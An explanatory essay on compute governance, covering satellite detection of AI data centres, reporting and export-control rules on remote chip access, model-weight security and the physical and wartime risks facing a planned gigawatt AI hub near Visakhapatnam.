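Compute governance means using control over AI compute, or information about it, to regulate how people develop and use AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard argument for it. Developing an AI system takes skilled people, data, algorithms and compute. Others can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost once they are published or stolen. In the 1970s, for example, the American government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Chips are physical objects, and the paper names four properties that make them easier to regulate.

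Compute is detectable, because a large training run needs thousands of chips in large buildings that draw a lot of power. The paper cites an estimate that only about 140 data centres of more than 100 MW existed in 2023. Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. It is quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed, while talent can't be measured this way. Its supply chain is concentrated, because TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds.

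A government can use these properties for visibility, allocation and enforcement. Visibility is knowing who is building what, for instance through compulsory reports of training compute or an international register of chips. Allocation is steering compute towards particular users, as governments do when they subsidise machine time for universities. Enforcement is stopping people who break the rules. The paper's enforcement ideas go as far as chips that cannot be linked into clusters above a certain size, or that start a risky training run only after several parties have agreed. Sastry and colleagues offer these as illustrations and disagree among themselves about which would be desirable.

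They focus on training because a finished model is much harder to track. A thief can run a stolen copy on relatively few chips, and nobody can check every computer that might hold one. They therefore think rules on how companies use AI would come too late for the most dangerous models unless other rules already applied during development.

### Large sites are hard to hide

Satellite tracking is the best public test of whether large data centres can be detected. Epoch AI recognises them by three features that warehouses and factories rarely combine: rows of cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and a substation. Its researchers found several Amazon buildings in Mississippi by scanning a county for freshly cleared land and comparing the buildings there with an Amazon site they already knew. While looking for a Meta site in Ohio, they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites.

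Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia shows how much satellite images can reveal about a site in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) dates the start of land clearing to October 2023 and the opening of the first building to June 2025. In March 2026 a crane still stood over another building and no vapour rose from its cooling towers, so Epoch AI did not yet count it as fully operational. By May cars were parked outside, and coloured streaks in the images showed that the fans were turning. A third building opened in August. Epoch AI put the campus at 170 MW of IT power and about 81,000 H100-equivalents, 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

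The estimate is fairly consistent with other evidence. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, Epoch AI's cooling model gives 286 MW for four buildings, one of which was not yet operating. The substation can supply 304 MW and the backup generators 230 MW. However, Huawei had announced the campus, so Horinger is better evidence about measuring a known site than about finding a secret one.

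Some of the Horinger figures also rest on things no satellite can see. Epoch AI multiplies the buildings' capacity by about 76%, the reported share of racks in use in the surrounding district. That appears to be how 286 MW of cooling becomes the 216 MW of IT power it expects when the fourth building opens:

286 MW × 0.76 ≈ 217 MW

A local occupancy figure therefore reduces the apparent capacity by about a quarter. The number of chips is also inferred from Huawei's sales and how long buyers take to install them.

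It is often harder to establish who uses a site than how large it is. A campus at Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, has about 123,000 H100-equivalents, about 50% more than Horinger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes the chips only as "possibly" owned and used by ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Pictures of a site's fans also cannot show whether its chips are training a model or answering questions.

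A building's appearance can also mislead. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of the company's own chips. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and estimated 1.5 GW for a single building, which was far too high. Sites under 100 MW are easy to miss and may together hold a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI compute in early December 2026, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Some of the rest may be missing only because the researchers started with large American sites, and outsiders cannot tell how much of it is hidden.

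A government has better sources than a research group because it can demand permits, electricity records and customs declarations. It can then check these against satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* also treats images as one tool for independent verification, using data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis as cases. But a regulator has to rely on the operator to learn what happens inside the building.

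### What an operator can tell a regulator

Governments already require some private companies to check their customers. Banks identify their customers and report suspicious payments, and airlines check passengers' identity and refuse to board some of them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes similar duties for companies that provide AI compute. These companies would protect the models on their machines from theft, record how much compute each customer uses, verify what customers say about themselves and their work, and refuse service to customers who break the law.

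Much of the record-keeping needs only information that operators already have. Suppose a customer rents 20,000 H100s for 60 days (5.2 million seconds). At 35% utilisation, the most it could put into one training run is roughly:

20,000 × 0.99 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 5.2 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The operator can estimate this from the bill without opening any files, although actual utilisation may be higher or lower. Heim and colleagues think that basic technical data would also let the operator distinguish large-scale training from inference. That seems plausible, because the two put very different loads on the network between the chips.

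The operator cannot tell from such data what text a model was trained on or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. To find out, it would have to inspect the customer's code and data, which few customers would accept. Heim and colleagues hope that chips with built-in encryption will eventually let customers prove these facts without revealing their data, but in 2024 this still needed research.

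One objection to keeping records is that they intrude on customers. Heim and colleagues answer that only customers with workloads worth tens of millions of dollars or more need to be covered, and Sastry and colleagues would also exempt small-scale computing. Under such a limit, a hospital that rents eight GPUs would have nothing to report. Large customers would still be covered, and the amount and timing of their computing can be a trade secret. A competitor that learned of a sudden order for 100,000 chips might infer that a new model is on the way, so the regulator would have to protect the records at least as well as the operator does.

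Customers can also split a training run between several operators, each of which sees only its own part. Methods such as DiLoCo make this easier. The operators' records would then be useful only if somebody could combine them, and an operator in a country that doesn't require records might not keep any. Heim and colleagues consider international adoption essential because strict rules in one country could drive the work to another.

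A more basic difficulty at Visakhapatnam is that Google is likely to be one of the largest users of the systems it runs, so it would be keeping records on itself. Heim and colleagues want a provider's internal use to count in the same way as a customer's. But self-reporting is a weak safeguard, and a government that relied on Google's records would need an outside auditor or its own inspectors.

### The main levers

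Besides the host state and the operator's home state, a state that exports chips can influence a data centre by setting terms for the chips' sale.

| Lever | Who can use it | What it reveals or controls | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting of clusters or training runs | Host, operator's home state, or a state where the developer sells its model | How much compute exists or went into a model | Earlier American order revoked; law in the EU for large models; announced in Malaysia |
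| Customer identification | Host, operator's home state, chip exporter | Who rents the chips and who owns the customer | Part of American export law; an Indian cybersecurity order dates from 2022 |
| Export licences | Chip exporter, chiefly the United States | Where chips go and which companies may use them | Law, in a new form since November |
| Location checks on chips | Chip exporter or host | Whether chips have moved | Proposed in the US Senate |
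| Inspection | Host, or others with its consent | Whether reports match the equipment | Mostly proposals for AI-specific checks |
| Terms for land, power or tax relief | Host | Whatever the parties agree | In use for site and investment terms |

### Reporting

The United States briefly had the most direct reporting rule. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and very large computing clusters. President Trump revoked it after taking office in January 2025. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, found no comprehensive federal AI law in its place.

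The European Union has a law, the AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk and gives its developer extra duties, including notifying the European Commission. On the assumptions used earlier, a gigawatt site full of H100s would reach the EU's threshold in about 14 hours and the old American one in less than six days.

The European duty applies to models offered in the EU, wherever they were trained. If Google trained a model in Visakhapatnam and offered it in France, it would have to notify the European Commission, but nothing in the European law would require it to tell the Indian government. India would need its own rule, and Malaysia may provide an example. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets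 Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). These figures would show how much compute the country hosts, but not what it is used for.

Any threshold in FLOP also becomes outdated. Better chips make a given amount of training cheaper, so more companies cross the threshold. Better algorithms produce the same ability with less computing, so a dangerous model may one day stay below it. Sastry and colleagues concede that specialised models can already be dangerous at low compute, and they recommend reviewing the controls periodically. A regulator can easily change the number, but no single number separates the models it worries about from the rest.

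Training thresholds have another weakness now that inference matters more. A developer can often get better answers from a finished model by letting it compute for longer, and a count of training FLOP leaves out that computation. Reports on cluster size avoid this problem because they count chips whether the chips are used for training or inference. A regular report on installed chips, plus notice of exceptionally large training runs, is therefore probably the more useful requirement for a host country.

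### Knowing who the customers are

Executive Order 14110 also directed American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. The new export rule brings back customer checks through the duties it places on chip suppliers. A supplier may not ignore signs that a data centre will serve restricted companies. *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a guide by the law firm Katten, explains that if a data centre refuses to give information about its customers, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. An operator in Mumbai that wants American chips thus has good reason to find out who owns its customers, even if no Indian law requires it.

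The checks also cover companies whose ultimate parent is Chinese and customers that train or provide models for Chinese companies. But an operator can trace ownership only as far as available company records allow. In the Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says he suspects that loose rules on disclosing who is behind a company are one reason Brazil received special treatment in the rule.

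Governments have the strongest case for requiring customer checks where compute use is hard to estimate from outside. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, but claims to be accurate only to within an order of magnitude. The two main unknowns are smuggling and remote access. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. Satellites cannot resolve either unknown, but operators' customer lists could resolve much of the uncertainty about remote access.

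India has required something similar for cybersecurity. In April 2022 CERT-In, the government agency that responds to cyberattacks, ordered data centres and cloud providers to record their customers' validated names and addresses, ownership and reasons for hiring the service, and to keep the records for at least five years after the customer leaves. The order was not written for AI and has no compute threshold, but India could build on it if it wanted to know who rents large numbers of chips in Visakhapatnam.

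### Export licences, from the diffusion rule to November 2026

The Biden administration published its AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, a few days before leaving office. The rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. Close allies could have bought freely, while arms-embargoed countries such as China would have faced a near-total ban. India was in the large middle group, whose chip purchases would have been capped. An American company with special approval could have placed up to 7% of its AI compute in any one country in that group.

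That limit could have slowed the hub's early phases. At the end of 2025, 7% of Google's compute was about 350,000 H100-equivalents, well short of the 1.0 to 1.8 million that a gigawatt site full of Ironwood chips would hold. Google's total is growing fast, so the limit might have stopped constraining the hub before it was full, but the amount of compute Google could install in India would have depended on how much it built elsewhere.

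The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, which left the older controls in place. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), these required licences for exports to about 40 countries and for sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China and certain other states. India was not in any of the country groups concerned. The controls had a large gap, however, because Chinese companies that could not buy chips could still rent them. Fedasiuk, citing the White House, says that the Chinese developer Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia servers in Thailand.

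The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, tried to close the gap with a rule that came into force on 19 November 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC*, 2026). Pressure had grown over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that supplies Chinese customers with computing from Southeast Asia and is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to or for companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country.

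TPP, or total processing performance, is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

This agrees with the figure of about 750 reported in the press. For Ironwood, which performs about 4,600 trillion 8-bit operations per second, the threshold would be roughly 330 chips. Both numbers are small compared with the number of chips the hub could hold. If Google filled the site with 600,000 H100s, Chinese customers could use only about 0.13% of them before a licence was required.

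But a customer just below the threshold could in principle repeat the pretraining of DeepSeek's V3 model in less than half a year. Prabhakar and colleagues report that DeepSeek used 2.788 million GPU-hours for that pretraining in 2024, on H800 chips with the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but slower links. Dividing the hours by 760 chips gives about 3,700 hours, or five months, and more efficient methods would shorten the time further. The threshold is low enough to cover today's largest projects, but it offers little protection against a developer willing to spend months training one modest model.

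The rule deals with dispersed computing by counting "linked data centers" together if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The three campuses around Visakhapatnam would probably count as one site under that test. A customer could still spread its work over unconnected operators, each of which might stay below the limit.

A data centre may also need a licence when it later changes how its chips are used, for example by transferring them from Indian customers to Chinese ones, even if it was not party to the original sale. Data centres that were already serving restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The Commerce Department decides case by case. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts or products for users, are exempt.

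An export licence can also carry conditions. Since January 2026 the American government has considered applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China. According to the Russian trade site ServerNews, the exporter must show that the sale does not leave American buyers short, the Chinese customer must have procedures to comply with export controls, and the chips must be available for independent testing in the United States. In principle, the American government could attach similar conditions to licences for chip exports to other countries.

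### What the new rule means for India

India has no general licence requirement under the new rule. The rule introduced one for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in India's IT ministry, called India a "trusted partner" and said the restrictions do not extend to its data centres, according to Pravda.Ru's *US Semiconductor Export Controls Unlikely to Disrupt India's AI Infrastructure*. Pravda.Ru is a weak source, but the statement is consistent with the list of countries.

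Taken literally, though, it goes too far, because the limit on serving Chinese companies applies to data centres anywhere. If Google plans to rent a thousand H100s in Visakhapatnam to a Chinese company, it would seem to need a licence for the chips like any other supplier. Most Indian customers will never notice the rule, but it matters for a hub with international subsea cables, whose customers may be anywhere. It means that the American government has already partly decided who may use the building.

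India could also join the list later. Fedasiuk describes the five countries as a first step and expects Washington to consider others. The Commerce Department says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond by restricting imports or blacklisting companies.

If India were added on the same terms, Google would have a considerable advantage over Indian rivals. Chips for companies headquartered in the United States need only monthly reports, not the new country licence. The exemption covers these companies' local subsidiaries, so Google's Indian company, Raiden Infotech, should qualify. An Indian cloud company would have to apply for a licence to buy the same chips from Nvidia. Sastry and colleagues list the concentration of power among the risks of compute governance. This exemption is a good example, because rules meant to keep chips from China can also strengthen the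 few American companies that already own most of them.

The legal basis is not entirely secure. Fedasiuk says the Commerce Department considered controlling remote computing in the mid-2000s, until its lawyers concluded that it lacked the authority. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about earlier data-centre projects "contestable". According to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026), the House of Representatives has passed a bill that would explicitly extend export controls to remote access, but it is not yet law. The department is accepting comments on its rule until 19 January 2027 and could still change the threshold.

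American export law has become stricter about who rents chips, but the new rule abolishes the diffusion rule's licence requirement for exporting the parameters of the most advanced models. It also ends a programme that let approved data centres import chips more easily.

### Location checks and inspections

Some bills in the US Senate would have the Commerce Department track AI chips to prevent their diversion to prohibited places. One tracking method uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. A reply within one millisecond means that the chip is at most 100 km of cable away. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is farther away, because network faults can also cause delays.

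Location checks would help against smuggling but not against remote access. A chip at Tarluvada could serve a customer in Shenzhen and still pass every check. This is perhaps the clearest reason export policy has shifted its focus from where chips are to who uses them.

Indian officials inspecting a data centre could compare serial numbers with customs records and check whether the power meters agree with the operator's reports. The United States has no right to inspect sites in India without India's consent, although it could make access a condition of a licence. Inspectors could not tell from the racks which jobs had run, so they would also need the operator's logs. Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that no practical means for spot checks had been developed under either the American order or the European AI Act, and most ideas for inspecting AI compute remain proposals.

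### India's conditions on the hub

India and Andhra Pradesh control the hub's land, environmental clearances, electricity licence and tax relief, and they can attach conditions to each. The tax holiday for foreign cloud providers already requires them to use data centres in India, but that determines only the location of the chips and leaves providers free to choose which models run on them.

The other known terms are similar, covering plots, borrowing against the land, power supply and effects on the surroundings. The land agreements or the state's incentive order may contain clauses on computing that press reports have not mentioned. Google is also subject to India's general law, which Prabhakar and colleagues describe as a combination of data-protection law and an AI governance structure that is still developing. They warn against treating voluntary guidance as legally enforceable.

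To learn what the hub does, India could make part of the tax relief depend on a yearly report of installed chips by type, the approximate split between training and inference, and any training run above a chosen size. The report would have to include Google's own use. If Google failed to report, withholding a year's tax relief would cost it money without interrupting anyone's service. This would be easier to enforce than a threat to cut off the power, which would be far too severe for a late report and would affect every customer in the building. An independent auditor could check the totals against electricity use and customs records, and the state would not need to see any customer's data.

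## What security risks come with a few very large sites?

Nearly every accident or attack causes a greater loss at a larger site, which is also a more tempting target, but its owner can guard it better. Concentration helps most against the theft of AI models, because fewer places hold a copy, and least in a war. Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, and Ukrainian drones hit three Russian data centres in October. Both operators had spread their systems over several sites, but each lost more than one site. The three campuses around Visakhapatnam could also fail together, most plausibly in a cyclone.

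### Sabotage in peacetime

Accelerators overheat within minutes if their cooling stops, so an attacker can shut down a data centre without getting near the chips. The cooling units, transformers and generators mostly stand outdoors. In April 2013 gunmen fired at the Metcalf electricity substation near San Jose, California, from outside its fence and disabled 17 transformers. The utility avoided a large blackout by rerouting power, but repairs took almost a month.

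Well-known sites attract people who overestimate what an attack would achieve. In April 2021 the FBI arrested Seth Pendley, a Texan who planned to blow up an Amazon data centre in Virginia. He thought this would destroy about 70% of the internet, according to the US Justice Department, but the damage would have been far smaller.

One large site is cheaper to guard than several small ones with the same total area. If one square plot replaced three equal square plots, the fence would be 42% shorter, and one team could watch the whole site. Saboteurs on the ground would therefore probably be less likely to succeed at a larger site, but do more damage if they did.

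Fences don't stop drones. Chris Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in Scientific American that operators can put screens around generators and ventilation units or hang nets over them. But aviation law usually forbids operators to jam or shoot down a drone without official permission, and some newer drones send no radio signals to jam. Active air defence therefore falls to the host state, which can protect one site more easily than ten.

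### Losing power, or leaving the grid

On 10 July 2024, a surge arrester failed on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster of data centres. Automatic equipment repeatedly tried to restore the line, and the local voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds. About 60 data centres switched to backup power, and roughly 1,500 MW of demand left the grid at once. A review by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid, found that voltage and frequency rose but stayed within safe limits. Staff had to reconnect many of the data centres by hand, which took hours.

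The backup systems worked as designed. Many of them count voltage dips, and after about three within a minute they disconnect the site and keep it off the grid. This protects the computers, but when many sites use the same setting, a small fault can cause a large loss of demand. A power system has to match supply and demand every second, so a sudden loss of demand can be as dangerous as the loss of a power station. Disconnecting a single gigawatt campus could remove two-thirds as much demand as was lost in the Virginia event.

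A very large site is probably less likely to lose power, since an operator with a gigawatt of load can afford its own substations and duplicate lines. But more is lost if the power does fail, and the site's size also increases the risk to everyone else on the grid.

A slower kind of stress comes from steady demand. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, a study from April 2026, measured it with a simple ratio:

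Power Stress Index = yearly data-centre demand ÷ yearly electricity supply in the region

In the study, a value above 0.25 suggests that a region may need new transmission lines or extra plants for peak hours, and a value above 0.40 counts as extreme. The projected values for 2030 are nearly 0.5 in Ireland, more than 0.25 in Oregon and between 0.20 and 0.30 in Virginia. Texas, Japan and Australia stay below 0.10 because their power systems are larger and more varied. Fewer than ten regions account for almost two-thirds of the projected demand, and the six companies' electricity demand rises from 118 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024 to between 239 and 295 TWh in 2030.

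The regional results come from a weak method. Chen and colleagues used a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, to predict where the companies would build, based on company reports, policy documents and news articles. An optimistic tone about a region raised the predicted probability of building there. They checked their total against 265 TWh, a figure they derived from the International Energy Agency's forecast, but a plausible total does not show that the regional split is right. The index also compares yearly sums, so it cannot predict an event like the one in Virginia.

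The ratio is still useful for a known site. A gigawatt running all year uses about 8.8 TWh. Andhra Pradesh uses roughly 80 TWh a year, so the Visakhapatnam hub alone has an index of about 0.11. If the hub drew the 2,091 MW in the state's filings, the index would be about 0.23, just under the level Chen and colleagues worry about. The state's supply will grow before 2031, but so will demand from other data centres.

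New power stations may lag behind new data centres. Ma (2026), in *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States*, compared American counties between 2010 and 2024 and found a jump in new generating capacity about three years after a county's first data centre. The margin of error for that estimate includes zero, so the evidence for a delay is only suggestive.

### Losing cables

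A cut cable can separate a site from distant users even while its chips keep running. Seventeen submarine cables in the Red Sea carry most of the data traffic between Europe, Asia and Africa, according to *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026). In September 2025 several of them broke near Jeddah. Traffic kept moving over other routes, but Microsoft warned Azure customers of longer delays through the Middle East, and the monitoring group NetBlocks recorded slower connections in countries including India and Pakistan.

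More work depends on a cable that serves a large data centre, but the size of the site does not affect whether a ship's anchor cuts the cable. A large site can also justify new routes that a small one could not, such as the three cables planned for Visakhapatnam.

### Theft of model weights

A model's weights are the numerical parameters that training produces at great expense. Anyone who copies them can run the model on their own chips without paying to train it, and can remove its safeguards. The owner cannot take the copy back. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began giving researchers access to its LLaMA model, somebody posted the weights online.

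RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues, is the standard reference on preventing the theft of model weights. It describes 38 ways to steal them, including ordinary hacking, bribing staff and getting physical access to machines. It also proposes five security levels, based on the kind of attacker a developer wants to stop.

| Level | Attacker the defences should stop |
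|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Those states' top-priority operations |

Nevo and colleagues did not think any company could reach level 5 at the time without help from national security agencies. One of their main recommendations is to keep all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, which favours fewer sites.

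Suppose each site that holds a model has a 1% chance per year of a breach in which the weights leave the building. With one site, the yearly chance of theft is 1%. With ten independent sites it is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

A single successful theft from any site, however small, gives the thief the whole model. A company that runs a model in ten countries therefore needs good security in all ten. Splitting a training run across sites using data parallelism has the same drawback, because each site holds a full copy of the model.

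Developers mostly set security requirements for a model and apply them wherever it runs. The 2025 version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework recommends protection roughly equal to RAND's security levels 2 to 4, depending on how dangerous a model's abilities are. In May 2025, Anthropic announced stricter protection for its most capable models. It requires two people to approve access to the weights and limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. A thief could copy a trillion-parameter model (16 terabits) in 27 minutes at 10 Gbit/s, but it would take more than 18 days at 10 Mbit/s, which gives the company time to notice. Anthropic did not claim that these measures would stop the most sophisticated state attackers or insiders.

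Developers publish much less about their terms for particular sites abroad. Google has not said whether its most capable models will run in Visakhapatnam, or what access staff from the Adani and Airtel companies will have to the rooms with the chips. Staff access matters because locks and encryption designed to stop outsiders help less against people who are allowed in the building. The November 2026 American export rule dropped the planned licence requirement for sending the most advanced models' parameters abroad, so whether to run those models in Visakhapatnam is largely Google's decision.

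### Data centres in war

On 2 March 2026, Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), confirmed that drones had directly hit two of its facilities in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and that another had landed near a facility in Bahrain and damaged it. The United States and Israel had begun attacking Iran on 28 February. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) quotes Amazon as saying that the strikes caused structural damage and disrupted power, and that fighting the fires caused water damage.

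Amazon designed its cloud on the assumption that sites would fail one at a time. It divides each cloud region into availability zones, each with one or more data centres, so that one zone can take over if another fails. The strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE at once, so customers who kept their data in one and their backups in the other could lose both copies. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) reports outages at Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, Emirates NBD, First Abu Dhabi Bank and the ride-hailing and delivery app Careem. At first the third zone worked normally except for services that relied on the other two (w.media, *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*), but by September Amazon listed all three as affected.

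In Bahrain, damage to a second zone in April took the whole region offline. On 15 September Amazon said it could not recover data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. Most customers had moved by then, because Amazon had been telling them to leave since March. Christian points out that customers legally required to keep their data inside the country could not restore their services abroad and had to wait.

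The strikes on Yandex show how the damage grows with each site lost. Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, has five or six large data centres, depending on the source. Ukrainian drones hit its Sasovo site on 8 October 2026, its Kaluga site a day later and its site in the Vladimir region on 10 October. After the Sasovo strike, connectivity on Yandex's network fell to about 70% of normal, according to NetBlocks figures in Antoniuk's *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (2026). Yandex moved work to its other sites, and its main consumer services kept running. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) and Mint's *Why are data centres modern wartime targets?* report that email, payments and navigation were faltering after all three strikes and that Yandex had not restored them by 12 October. A source who knows the company's systems had told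 the Russian outlet The Bell that Yandex could tolerate losing one data centre, but that losing two would cause serious problems and losing three could threaten its core services (UA.NEWS's *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers*).

Sasovo and Vladimir also housed the three supercomputers that Yandex used to train its AI models. Yandex has not said whether the machines survived. Sanctions would make their Nvidia chips hard to replace, so the strikes could set back Russian AI development for longer than they disrupt email.

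The Ukrainian hosting company MiroHost was much better protected because its reserve capacity was farther away. On 23 September a Russian attack destroyed a MiroHost data centre in Kyiv. According to Stokel-Walker, only about one customer in 20 was affected because the company had reserved computing capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia.

None of these sites was close to a gigawatt. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* puts the Kaluga campus, the country's largest, at 63 MW. Smaller data centres can therefore be wartime targets, and what a site is used for and what stands near it seem to matter more than its size. The American military runs some of its work on AWS, and Iran's Fars News Agency said Iran had targeted the Bahrain facility to find out how such centres support enemy operations. It is not known whether the strikes disrupted any military work.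 The Sasovo site stands on the grounds of a machine-tool plant that supplies Russia's defence industry, and it was initially unclear which of the two the drones were meant to hit (The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack*).

An attacker could still do far more damage per drone at a gigawatt site. The UAE seems to have reached the same conclusion about its planned 5 GW AI campus near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE, the first gigawatt of the campus, as a potential target. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, cites unnamed sources who say the government will probably spread the later phases across the country, put some buildings underground and add air defences. G42, which leads the project,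 says work is going to plan.

### Threatening a rival's data centres

Some strategists think the vulnerability of data centres could keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, warn that one state could build AI far more capable than any human. That state could then dominate the others, or lose control of the system and endanger everyone. Its rivals would therefore have strong reasons to stop the project before it was finished.

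States could act against a rival's AI project first by spying and covertly interfering with training, then by launching cyberattacks on power and cooling, and finally by bombing the data centres. If each leading state can do this to the others, none can expect to win by racing ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argue that it already roughly exists. To keep it stable, they want states to make clear how they would respond to a dangerous project, and to build large data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

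A common objection is that states cannot observe their rivals' AI work well enough. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a state could miss a breakthrough or mistake harmless work for one. Satellites cannot show what a site's chips are computing, so false alarms are a real danger. In a 2025 commentary, three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, question the comparison with nuclear weapons because nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, while this doctrine relies on the threat of striking first, which could make a crisis more dangerous. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied later that year that nuclear deterrence also worked with vague red lines and incomplete information.

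The strikes of 2026 support part of each side's case. They show that states are willing to attack data centres and that a single drone can do lasting damage. But these attacks happened in wars that had already begun, and no state is known to have abandoned an AI project because of one. If the Reuters sources are right, the UAE has responded to the threat by dispersing and hardening its sites, which would make future threats less effective. A developer can also keep copies of a model elsewhere and resume training on other chips. This evidence suggests that the threat of a strike could delay a project but would be unlikely to stop it permanently.

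### One site or three

Dispersal does not necessarily reduce the average loss. Suppose that any site has a 2% chance each year of an event that destroys it. One large site then has an expected yearly loss of 2% of its capacity. Three sites with a third of the capacity each have the same expected loss:

3 × ⅓ × 2% = 2%

If the three sites fail independently, the chance of losing all capacity in a given year is 0.02³, or one in 125,000, compared with one in 50 for the single site. Smaller losses become more frequent, however, because the chance of losing at least one site rises to 5.9%.

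Now suppose that half of each site's 2% annual risk comes from a 1% chance of an event that would destroy all three sites together, such as a war or a very severe storm. The other half comes from risks that are independent between sites.

| | Expected loss per year | Chance of losing any site | Chance of losing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site | 2% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Three sites, independent failures | 2% | 5.9% | 0.0008% |
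| Three sites, half the risk shared | 2% | 4.0% | 1.0% |

The shared cause makes a total loss about 1,250 times more likely than it would be if the sites failed independently. Having three sites instead of one then only halves the chance of a total loss. The three Yandex strikes were not independent, because the same attacker chose all three targets.

Whether one campus or three sites is better also depends on the work. A service that can run on two-thirds of its chips benefits from three sites because it can keep running if one fails. A conventional training run that needs all three would stop whenever one failed, so it would stop more often than on a single campus. Methods such as Decoupled DiLoCo, however, let the remaining sites continue training.

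### How exposed is the Visakhapatnam hub?

Having three campuses gives Google useful protection against local accidents. If the chips are divided in the same proportions as the electricity in the state's filings, a fire or substation failure that closed Tarluvada, the largest campus, would leave 56% of the capacity running. Losing Adavivaram would leave 78%. An attacker using small drones would need to reach all three campuses to shut down the whole hub, and one of them is 30 km from the city.

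A cyclone seems the most likely way for the whole hub to stop at once, because one storm can cover all its sites. Cyclone Hudhud hit Visakhapatnam on 12 October 2014 with winds of about 180 km/h, damaged the airport and left much of the city without electricity for days. Buildings can withstand such winds if engineers plan for them. Power lines and the outdoor fans of an air-cooled campus are more vulnerable, and diesel generators run only as long as fuel trucks can get through.

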